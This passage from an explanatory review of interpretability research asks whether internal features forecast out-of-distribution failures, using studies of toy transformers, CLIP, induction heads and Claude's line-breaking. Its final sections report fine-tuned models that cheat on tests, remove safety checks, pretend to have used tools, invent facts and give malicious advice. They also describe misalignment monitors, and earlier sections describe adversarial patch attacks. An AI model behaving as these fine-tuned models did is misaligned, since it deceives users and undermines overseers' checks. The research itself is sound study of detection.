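Retraining works well only if the deletion is nearly complete. Muhamed and colleagues cut the ordinary autoencoders' dictionaries to an eighth of their size, so that many features were missing. After deletion, accuracy on the worst group was only 48.6 per cent. Retraining raised it to 57.1, but the classifier's answers still matched gender 68.8 per cent of the time. Some information about gender had survived the deletion, and because gender still predicted every label in the training data, retraining did not penalise the classifier for using it. With specialised dictionaries of the same small size, accuracy on the worst group was 78.8 per cent after deletion and 88.5 after retraining.

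Deleting the wrong features can do more harm than deleting too few. In the Gemma-2-2B experiment, Karvonen and colleagues deliberately removed the profession features, and the classifier relied on gender instead. Someone who wanted to classify professions but mistook those features for irrelevant ones would have produced the same result by accident. The calculation can remove either cue equally well, and only the person's judgement determines which one counts as spurious.

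A developer whose data includes only male professors and female nurses can't detect either of these failures by testing, because a classifier that follows gender and one that follows profession get the same score. To tell them apart, the developer would need some biographies of male nurses or female professors. A few dozen would be enough to reveal a worst-group accuracy of 57 per cent, and the developer could also use them to retrain the last layer.

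## Can internal patterns show which of several rules a network has learned?

Li and colleagues recreated the problem of telling gender from profession in a task simple enough that they could write out the competing rules exactly. They tried to predict which rule each network would follow from its internals on familiar data.

### Two rules for parentheses

The networks read a string of up to 40 opening and closing parentheses and label it true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Under a rule called EQUAL-COUNT, the string is true if

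$$o(n) = c(n)$$

Under a stricter rule called NESTED, it is true if

$$o(n) = c(n) \quad\text{and}\quad o(j) - c(j) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } j \le n$$

The difference $o(j) - c(j)$ is the depth at position $j$. The string `())(` has two opening and two closing parentheses, so EQUAL-COUNT labels it true. Its depth at successive positions is 1, 0, −1, 0. The third symbol is a closing parenthesis with no earlier opening parenthesis left to match, so NESTED labels the string false.

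Every training string either satisfied both rules and was labelled "true", like `(())`, or satisfied neither and was labelled "false", like `((()`. A nested string always has equal counts, so the rules disagree only on strings with equal counts but bad nesting, like `())(`. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data and used them as the OOD test. These strings are all false under NESTED, so OOD accuracy is the share that a network labels "false". A network that follows NESTED scores 100 per cent, and one that follows EQUAL-COUNT scores 0.

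They trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers, varying the width, random seed and weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All of them reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, but they behaved very differently on the OOD strings. Sixty-six scored exactly 0, and 61 of these had only one layer. Twenty-eight, all with two or three layers, scored 90 per cent or more, but only three of them followed NESTED without exception.

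Another 18 networks clustered at about 55 per cent and gave nearly identical answers. They labelled an OOD string true if it began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise. This rule would give low accuracy on the training data, so the networks must have used something else there. A list of rules that fit the training data would therefore have omitted the parenthesis rule. All 18 networks had one layer and no weight decay. The remaining 158 networks scored in between, some close to 0, so many did not follow any one rule consistently.

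### Heads that track depth

Li and colleagues examined how much weight each attention head gives, at the end-of-string marker, to each earlier symbol. They call a symbol a violation if the depth there is below zero. They call a head hierarchical if it favours the same one of the two groups, violations or non-violations, on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both.

There are two types of attention head. A violation-detecting head gives more weight to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last symbol of the string is itself a violation, and otherwise gives more weight to non-violations. On `())(`, a violation-detecting head would give most weight to the third symbol, which shows that the string is badly nested. The last symbol isn't a violation, because the string ends at depth 0, so a sign-matching head would give more weight to the other three symbols.

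A network that tracks depth seems more likely to have learned the rule that depends on depth, and the results supported this. One-layer networks never had hierarchical heads and never learned NESTED. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 per cent of those that had a hierarchical head on familiar strings scored above 50 per cent on the OOD strings. But only 68 per cent of the deeper networks that scored above 50 per cent had such a head. A network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention, so the absence of a hierarchical head is weaker evidence against NESTED than its presence is for it.

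These figures come from the same networks in which Li and colleagues had studied the pattern. For a stricter test, they fitted predictors on 150 networks and applied them to the other 120, repeating this with 50 random splits. They also held out all 30 networks with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, and tested predictors fitted on the rest. The table gives the AUC-ROC for identifying networks that follow NESTED, where 0.5 is chance level.

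| Predictor | Random split | Combination left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The attention statistics are simple quantities that don't involve nesting, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. They did slightly better than the heads that people can interpret.

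With random splits, the training settings alone predicted the rule better than any internal measure did. The reversal in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the settings were almost bound to score near 0.5 there. The 30 networks left out together share the same depth and weight decay, so only width could distinguish them, and width made no significant difference to the rule a network learned. The heads' score of 0.73 is more useful, because it shows that they carry information about differences between networks with the same depth and weight decay. McCoy and colleagues found such differences among their 100 BERT networks, and no list of settings can predict them.

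### Moving the right verb

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. The network should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). In the training sentences, the first auxiliary is always the one in the main clause, so both rules produce the same question.

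The hierarchical and linear rules form different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The training procedure came from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), which found that whenever a network's accuracy on unfamiliar sentences stabilised during training, it did so at either 100 or 0 per cent. When the training data was mixed, the random seed could determine which of the two the network reached.

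This time the internal sign was a particular kind of attention head in the first three layers. On at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences, such a head gives more than a fifth of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network writes the question. Fifty-nine networks had at least one such head, and 76 per cent of them favoured the hierarchical rule on OOD sentences. Of all the networks that favoured that rule, 85 per cent had such a head. The AUC-ROC was 0.76 for predictions on networks left out of the fitting.

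The evidence here is weaker than for parentheses. The percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks favoured the hierarchical rule, so always predicting that rule would be correct for 67 per cent of them, while predicting it only when the head is present would be correct for about 72 per cent.

It is also less clear why the sign should work. On familiar sentences the main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it might be detecting either. Li and colleagues named the head "Main Auxiliary-Detecting", which fits their hypothesis, but its attention pattern on familiar sentences would equally justify "first auxiliary-detecting". It took out-of-distribution results from many networks to show which rule the head is associated with.

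### A sign that works against its own rule

If hierarchical heads produce the nesting behaviour, disabling them should weaken it. Li and colleagues forced every head in a network to attend equally to all earlier symbols, which removed any attention pattern but left the rest of the network unchanged. OOD accuracy fell as expected in networks with violation-detecting heads, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads had therefore been suppressing the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same result, as did replacing each head's attention pattern with its average.

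The reason may be that all the OOD strings end at depth 0, so a sign-matching head directs attention away from the violations that prove a string is badly nested. This may do no harm on training strings. Weight decay tends to remove unused parts of a network, but it made these heads more common, so Li and colleagues don't think they are left over from early training. They suggest that the heads are either a by-product of learning NESTED or a component that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

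The reversal applies to heads that are sign-matching on the OOD strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the OOD ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to lower OOD accuracy, so most of the heads they used for forecasting did not work against the rule. In the question-formation networks, the heads predicted the rule somewhat, but ablating them changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point either way.

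Testing the parentheses networks only on familiar data would have revealed little of this. Flattening all attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that other parts of the network can compensate for the loss on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. If so, an ablation that has no effect on familiar data is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

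Someone who only wants to predict behavior can still use the heads to choose between trained networks, but a developer who trained a network to have more sign-matching heads might make it worse at handling nesting. Predictive features can also be causal, since Huang and colleagues found that in language models the most robust predictors of correct answers were features with a distinctive causal role.

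Conversely, researchers sometimes find the cause but can't use it to predict much. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the seed. They then trained each network further to calculate angles between lines that join cities. The cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and the OOD test mixed the two groups. The networks had nearly the same loss before this extra training, but their OOD accuracy afterwards ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

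Yang and Park trained two poorly performing networks to reproduce the internal representation of one of the best, which raised their out-of-distribution accuracy to 27 and 28 per cent. Training them to imitate its outputs instead left them among the worst, so the representation was a cause of the difference. But Yang and Park did not know which property made the representation good. When they used a probe to rank the networks before the extra training, the top tenth contained only 7 of the 15 that later did well, and summaries of the representation's geometry barely correlated with the results.

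### The need for many comparable networks

Li and colleagues could check their sign because they had hundreds of similar networks and knew how each behaved on OOD data. A company with one large language model lacks both the comparison networks and the record of their OOD behavior. Li and colleagues add that in larger models, random variation has less effect and individual heads matter less, so a sign as simple as one head may not exist.

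*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) accepts the objection that most models come without alternative seeds. It adds that existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because particular research and commercial interests determined which ones people built. It recommends families of open models such as Pythia, which has versions with different seeds. Two Pythia sizes, with 160 and 410 million parameters, have ten runs each. Ten runs are very few for establishing a correlation as modest as those in the parentheses study, and the models are small by current standards.

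Another difficulty is the extrapolator's circle. Confirming the sign requires badly nested strings, and anyone who has those strings can test a new network on them directly. The sign saves work only if it carries over to a shift, or a kind of network, for which no test exists. A mild test of this, leaving out one combination of depth and weight decay, lowered the AUC-ROC from 0.85 to 0.73.

### Barriers between networks

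Comparing networks' weights can also reveal groups that follow different rules. The split among McCoy's 100 BERT networks, between those that used syntax and those that treated a sentence as a bag of words, comes from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They took two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, blended the weights in various proportions, and measured the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of each blend on familiar data. If the loss rises well above that of both originals, there is a barrier between them. Its height is

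$$\text{BH}(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ \mathcal{L}\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \big(\alpha\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \Big]$$

The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any section of the line between the two networks. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points along the line is 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5. The barrier between the end points is only 0.1, but the barrier between the second and fourth points is 0.4, so the convexity gap is 0.4. The gap can reveal two separate valleys even when neither network is at the bottom of its valley.

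Juneja and colleagues calculated this gap for every pair of networks and grouped those with small gaps between them. Twelve of the 100 formed a separate cluster. On the word-overlap part of HANS, where the right answer is that one sentence does not imply the other, this cluster's average accuracy was 9.6 per cent and the larger one's was 30.1. On held-out MNLI examples, the averages were 83.9 and 84.4 per cent. The gaps also predicted HANS results when the researchers measured loss only on the training data. As networks trained on another task, those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it, so researchers may be able to recognise a network's strategy before training ends.

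The gap can show that two networks belong to different groups, but someone still has to find out what each group does. In the MNLI experiment, the small cluster generalised worse. In a test of grammatical judgement, one network out of 48 was separated from the others and did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources, so discarding outliers would have removed the best network.

There are other reasons for caution. The MNLI clusters also differed slightly in held-out accuracy. On a paraphrase recognition task, held-out scores separated the clusters more clearly than the stress test did, so the clusters may reflect something other than the heuristics the researchers had in mind. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained for longer, did better on the word-overlap test and showed no clear clusters.

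Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, offer a more general reason to expect barriers between networks that follow different rules. They count two networks as mechanistically similar if both ignore the same changes to the input, such as a new background. They argue that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if every straight line between them crosses a barrier, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of their units. In one experiment, they added small boxes to images, whose positions gave away the label. They found no barrier-free straight line between a network that had learned to use the boxes and one trained without them, although they easily found a curved path. Their definition of mechanistic similarity refers only to behaviour, and a barrier doesn't show which network relies on the boxes.

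*Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) applies this approach to languages. It compares adapters (small sets of added weights) trained in English with adapters trained in other languages. For language-understanding tasks, there was no barrier between them, and the English adapter already worked in the other language. How connected the adapters were depended strongly on the task. The comparison requires an adapter trained in the target language, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

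### Two layers that learn to fit together

Researchers can also watch a rule form inside a single network. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) use a copying task in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*. Each sequence contains random symbols and a segment that appears twice, and the network has to continue the second appearance. If A, B, C came earlier and the network has now read A, B again, it should predict C.

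A transformer with two layers can do this in two steps. At the position of C, a head in the first layer records that the previous symbol was B. When the network reaches the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and predicts C. This second head is called an induction head. It works only if it reads from the directions in the activations that the first head writes to.

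Song and colleagues measured this fit by taking the ten main directions in which the first head writes, as the columns of a matrix $V$, and the ten main directions that the second head reads, as the columns of $U$. Their score is

$$\text{sim} = \sigma_{\max}(U^{\top}V)$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. This equals the cosine of the smallest angle between any direction in one set's span and any direction in the other's. It is 1 if the heads share a direction and 0 if everything one writes is at right angles to everything the other reads.

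Early in training, the network only learned which symbols were common. This reduced its error on familiar sequences but not on out-of-distribution (OOD) sequences, where repeated segments were longer and all symbols were equally common. Around step 2,000, the OOD error dropped abruptly and the matching score jumped at the same time. A one-layer network never got past the early stage.

The jump shows how the network came to generalise, but held-out error on familiar sequences dropped too, so the change was also visible without looking inside the network. A variant of the experiment is closer to the parentheses problem. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool of fewer than 740, the network failed to learn the copying rule within 20,000 steps. With a small enough pool, it memorised the segments and still had low error on familiar sequences. Its attention patterns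 were very different from those of a network that had learned to copy, so they could distinguish the two networks when the error on familiar sequences could not.

Song and colleagues then looked for induction heads in language models with billions of parameters. They removed the 50 heads in each model that scored highest for this behaviour and tested the model on short reasoning problems. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary prompts but fell sharply on prompts that used arbitrary symbols in place of names or category labels. Removing 50 random heads did much less damage. As with the parentheses networks, a test on familiar inputs would have missed most of what the heads contribute, but here the heads supported OOD success. The experiment shows that this success depends on the heads, but not that their presence predicts which models will succeed, because every model has 50 highest-scoring heads.

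On school mathematics problems with worked examples, induction heads also mattered for familiar inputs. Removing 250 of them from Meta's Llama2-70B reduced accuracy on the standard problems from 59 to 1 per cent, while removing 250 random heads reduced it to 50 per cent. On versions with new numbers and with symbols in place of names, accuracy fell from 87 to 10 per cent without the induction heads and to 76 per cent without the random heads. Song and colleagues suggest that step-by-step solutions rely on copying intermediate results, which would make induction heads necessary whether or not the problem looks familiar.

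## Have internal analyses forecast failures that no test had shown?

Someone with no other networks for comparison has to work as Pfungst did with Hans: understand the mechanism, identify an input on which it should fail, and try that input. Several teams have done this with image classifiers and language models. The strength of their evidence depends on how many forecasts they tested, how many were correct, and whether someone could have found the same failures with less work by trying inputs without analyzing the network.

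### The whale and the baseball

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. The researchers ran a million ImageNet training photographs through an image classifier, InceptionV1, and recorded the activations at one random position in each. An algorithm placed these lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a small picture that would produce roughly that average. The resulting map of pictures is called an activation atlas.

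To find out which class a cell supports, they estimated how much its activations $h$ raise the class's score:

$$\text{effect on class } c \approx h \cdot \nabla_h\, \text{score}_c$$

This is the same kind of linear approximation as attribution patching. The researchers could then put the cells that favour one class on the left and those that favour a similar class on the right, and look for anything unexpected.

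When researchers compared an image classifier's "grey whale" and "great white shark" classes, one of the pictures on the shark side looked like the stitching on a baseball. A single detector apparently responded both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should push the classifier towards "great white shark". The researchers pasted in a small baseball, and the classifier's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball".

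The same method suggested that the classifier used its steam-locomotive detectors to recognise scuba divers' air tanks, and that adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan might make the classifier label it a wok, though the noodles worked less well. Carter and colleagues then tried ten sample patches, each on 1,000 training images of the relevant class, and the classifier switched to the predicted class on about two in five images. This rose to about half when they chose the best corner and patch size for each image. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it wasn't just covering up the original subject.

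A success rate of 40 per cent is impressive for a guess that a person made by looking at pictures of activations, but it is low for a method of fooling the classifier. Carter and colleagues say that adversarial patches, which a computer optimises directly to cause an error, are far more effective, and that another approach would probably find patches like theirs more systematically. Still, the atlas let them find these errors before they knew to look for them, and a person can understand why a baseball patch fools the classifier.

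In 2022, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the search for copy/paste attacks, which paste one natural image into another to make a classifier err. Their method, SNAFUE, optimises synthetic patches that cause a chosen error, then finds natural images that produce similar activations in the network and pastes those in. It reproduced earlier examples and found hundreds of new ones in an ImageNet classifier without human intervention. SNAFUE uses the activations only to narrow the search and tests each candidate by running the classifier, so its results don't depend on an explanation of the network being correct.

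### Written words in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied single units in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Many units respond to a theme in whatever form it appears. One responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". This suggests that dollar signs in a picture of something else could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and OpenAI reports that this happened with a picture of a dog. Handwritten words on paper also often made CLIP misclassify images.

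The team found the mechanism before it devised the attack. According to the author contributions note, Alec Radford proposed attacks with written words after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked. But Radford had also been the first to observe that CLIP was learning to read, which a person can notice without studying any units. Anyone who knew this might have thought of holding up a misleading label. Studying the finance unit did lead to a less obvious attack, which uses a string that doesn't name the wrong answer.

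Single units are an incomplete guide to what CLIP might get wrong. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco unit. They also found a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism and an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America. OpenAI presented these two units as warnings of possible bias in later applications. Such warnings are vaguer forecasts because they don't specify an input or an error that someone could check.

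### A language model that loses count

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) drew a forecast from a more detailed mechanism in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only a list of tokens, not an image of the page. To break a line correctly, it has to count the characters so far in the current line, compare that count with the length of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line.

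The model represents the count as a position along a curved line in its activations. Some attention heads compare the current count with the line width, and each responds most strongly at a particular difference between the two. Together, several of these heads give a good estimate of the space left. When the researchers replaced the count in the activations with a different one, this changed whether the model broke the line.

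Heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break back to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues found that in other kinds of text, these heads sometimes attend to the marker "@@" instead. The marker appears in records of changes to code, where it is a sensible place to restart a count. The researchers predicted that "@@" would disturb the count in ordinary prose, and inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads did attend to it, and the model, which had given a line break a probability of 0.79, no longer reliably predicted one. Inserting "@@" also disrupted the model's comparisons when they asked it directly which of two pieces of text was longer.

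The researchers then inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places in that example. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break, but it remained the most likely continuation. A few pairs lowered it much more, and most of those looked like code or delimiters, such as ">>" and "}}". The probability tended to fall further when the counting heads attended more to the inserted characters.

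This comparison makes the forecast much more convincing, because it shows that "@@" was an unusually harmful choice. Testing could also have found the failure with little compute, since 180 runs of the model turned up "@@" and several other harmful pairs that nobody had named. But a tester would first have had to think of inserting pairs of characters, and would not have known why code markers caused errors. All 180 tests used one example, so they don't show how often "@@" causes errors in other text.

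### The forecasts that nobody reported

It's hard to know how many forecasts like these failed. Carter and colleagues mention that some comparisons between classes reveal no useful patch, and that some of the atlas's pictures have no effect when pasted in, but they don't report how many they tried. Their figure of two in five measures how often a chosen patch changes the model's classification of an image, not how often a reader of the atlas picks a patch that works. If someone tried 30 patches and tested only the best ten on 1,000 images, we would learn little about the other 20 from the success rate of those ten.

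People who inspect dozens of heads or pictures tend to follow up the most promising ones, and published cases usually begin with one that worked. This isn't dishonest, and Carter and colleagues did include the disappointing noodle result. But we can't judge from a handful of successes how far to trust the next forecast. A method that uses a fixed rule to make a forecast for every input in a set provides better evidence, because its failures count against its score.

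### Concepts that point in similar directions

*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, which tries to predict which pairs of concepts a language model will fail to combine even though it can handle each one separately. For example, a model may know who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but give the wrong birth year for the author of *1984*.

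Their explanation starts from superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Suppose there are two dimensions, with concept 1 along $\mathbf{a}_1 = (1, 0)$ and concept 2 along $\mathbf{a}_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is their dot product, 0.8. If both concepts are present at strength 1, the activations are $(1.8, 0.6)$. A later layer could still recover both strengths exactly by dividing the second number by 0.6 to get the strength of concept 2, then subtracting 0.8 times that strength from the first number to get the strength of concept 1.

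When there is noise, the overlap makes the calculated strengths less accurate. If noise adds 0.1 to the second number, the same calculation gives 1.17 for concept 2 and 0.87 for concept 1. If the directions are even closer, with $\mathbf{a}_2 = (0.99, 0.141)$ and a cosine of 0.99, the same noise gives 1.71 for concept 2 and 0.30 for concept 1, so concept 1 appears much weaker than it is. If the directions were at right angles, the noise would change only concept 2's strength, by 0.1.

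For a set $S$ of directions involved in a question, Lu and colleagues define compositional interference as

$$\text{CI} = \max_{i \in S}\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\; j \neq i} |\cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}_j)|$$

With only two directions, this is half the size of their cosine, so the pairs above score 0.4 and about 0.5. Nobody knows a model's true concept directions, so the researchers estimate them from the activations at the end of each separate question, after subtracting the average for similar questions. They then keep only the combined questions for which the model got both parts right and rank them from highest interference to lowest.

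The table gives the results for two-step questions. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged questions that the model fails, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs. A random order scores the same as the model's failure rate.

| Model | Correlation of interference with correct answers | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
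| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.210 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.146 | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | 0.699 | 0.603 |

Lu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.855 for the first model, after sorting the questions into groups by interference and comparing the groups' accuracy. Both this and the −0.21 for single questions can be right, because averaging over a group removes most of what makes individual questions hard or easy. The group correlation is relevant to assembling a difficult test set, but the single-question correlation accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in whether a particular answer is wrong. *Lossy Superposition*, a conference version of the work, states in its abstract that a model "reliably composes" concepts at nearly right angles and fails when their directions are close, which is a much stronger claim than the single-question results support.

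The results also depend on how the researchers process the activations. Without subtracting the average for similar questions, the correlation for Llama becomes +0.178 and the ranking does slightly worse than a random order. The subtraction makes sense because groups of questions differ in both overall difficulty and typical interference, and these differences hide the pattern within each group. The researchers first identified the groups by eye, but an automatic procedure also worked for the other two models.

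The forecast also needs some test results, because the researchers chose which layer to measure by checking it against the model's results on a tenth of the combined questions before ranking the rest. This makes the method less attractive for two-step questions, since a computer can put them together automatically and test the model on all of them.

The method is more useful where combined inputs are expensive. Lu and colleagues treated a factual question in another language as a combination of a fact and a language. They estimated the fact's direction from the English question and the language's direction from ordinary text, so they could rank facts without translating them. For Llama-3.2-3B, the ranking was better than a random order in all ten languages, by between 0.059 (Korean) and 0.200 (Dutch). For two other models, it was better in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese with Qwen2.5-14B,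 perhaps because that model learned many facts directly from Chinese text. A company with a limited translation budget could use the ranking to decide what to translate first.

It's less clear how much of the predictive power comes from the particular network. In an experiment with SCAN, a toy language of commands such as "jump twice", researchers trained small networks on identical data with different seeds and kept 75. For each network, they ranked the commands once by its own geometry and once by the geometry of each of the other 74, then compared how well the 75 rankings predicted its errors. Counting from the worst, the ranking from a network's own geometry came 42nd on average, where 38th would mean it had no special value. So a network's own geometry predicts its errors only slightly better than the geometry of another network with the same training.

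In SCAN, interference was more strongly correlated with errors than two simple statistics of the training data were in 11 of 13 settings. The tests on language models compared interference only with a random order. Ranking combined questions by the model's confidence on each part would take little compute, but nobody knows whether interference would predict errors better. The angle between directions may also be an incomplete measure of interference. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that overlapping directions interfere only when their concepts are active together, and that the strength of the activations also matters.

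### Misalignment that spreads from one task

Some failures appear only after a developer fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further on a narrow task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This was the first report of emergent misalignment. It is an out-of-distribution failure because the fine-tuning data contained no questions of that sort. The researchers discovered it from the model's answers.

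In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 features whose activation had increased. They then steered the model with each of these features by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations.

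Ten features had the strongest effect on misalignment. The top one, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the rest. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious ones.

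They also varied the share of bad answers in the fine-tuning data. Misalignment became visible at 25 per cent bad answers for health advice and at 75 per cent for code. The toxic persona feature had already risen at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still 0. People cite this result when they say that the internal warning came before the behaviour.

"Before" here refers to a comparison between separate models, each produced from a different mixture, rather than to earlier and later stages of one model. The model with 5 per cent bad data scored 0 and stayed that way. Its raised feature is a useful indication of what would happen if a developer used more bad data, but it isn't a forecast that this model would misbehave. It could also mean that the model already misbehaved in ways that the 44 questions missed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives some support to the second possibility,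 reporting that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide large changes in particular behaviours, and that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to a real forecast. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that cheats on its tests, for instance by skipping them. This model also scored 0 on the main misalignment questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model fine-tuned on code that didn't cheat. Other tests showed that it was more likely to pretend to have used tools it didn't have, to remove safety checks and to invent facts. The feature's higher activity was therefore a sign of a problem that the main questions missed. However, the researchers ran the extra tests because they suspected subtler misbehaviour, and they don't say that the feature prompted this suspicion. Steering with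 the feature made the model more likely to remove safety checks and invent facts, but not to pretend to have used tools.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions were favourable. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, a few dozen questions were enough to reveal it, and the fine-tuning was short. They selected the ten features by their effect on misalignment. When features were ranked without the test questions, using only activations on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three related ones were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them there. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up that uses a similar method, people also choose features by hand, giving priority to those whose descriptions mention harmful content, manipulation or mockery. Reasoning models that had learned to give bad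 advice also occasionally wrote about a "bad boy persona" in their readable reasoning, which was an easier clue to find.

### Predicting a trait from the training data

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a simpler tool in 2025, the persona vector. They have a model answer questions under instructions to show a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and again under instructions to avoid it. The difference between the average activations gives a direction for the trait. Across many fine-tuned models, the shift in a model's activations along this direction correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait after fine-tuning. Shifts along the direction for a different trait also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86, so each vector probably partly reflects a general change for the worse.

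Measuring that shift requires a model that someone has already fine-tuned. To make a forecast before training, they compare each training answer $y_i$ to a prompt $x_i$ with the answer $y_i'$ that the original model would have given:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\mathbf{h}(x_i, y_i) - \mathbf{h}(x_i, y_i')\big]\cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's average activation over the answer. If the training answers lie further along the evil direction than the model's own answers would, training on them should make the model more evil. This measure did predict the trait after fine-tuning.

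*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) constructs its vectors by the same procedure and similarly reports that examples producing larger shifts along the evil direction led to stronger evil behaviour after fine-tuning. The largest shifts came from data written in the voice of an evil character, and smaller ones from merely incorrect advice. Someone reading the two data sets would have put them in the same order, so this comparison doesn't show that the vector adds anything beyond reading the data. The vector would be more useful for data that look harmless.

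### Watching a model during fine-tuning

OpenAI's mixtures don't show whether an internal signal appears before misaligned answers within a single training run. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) followed single runs in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activations had moved along each direction. They used a statistical model fitted to runs on four other data sets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. They called a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) dangerous if its actual rate was above 6 per cent.

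On 468 checkpoints from three new data sets, this method missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous ones and raised a false alarm on 2.0 per cent of the safe ones. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misbehaviour or at the same time, so fewer than 20 runs had an early warning.

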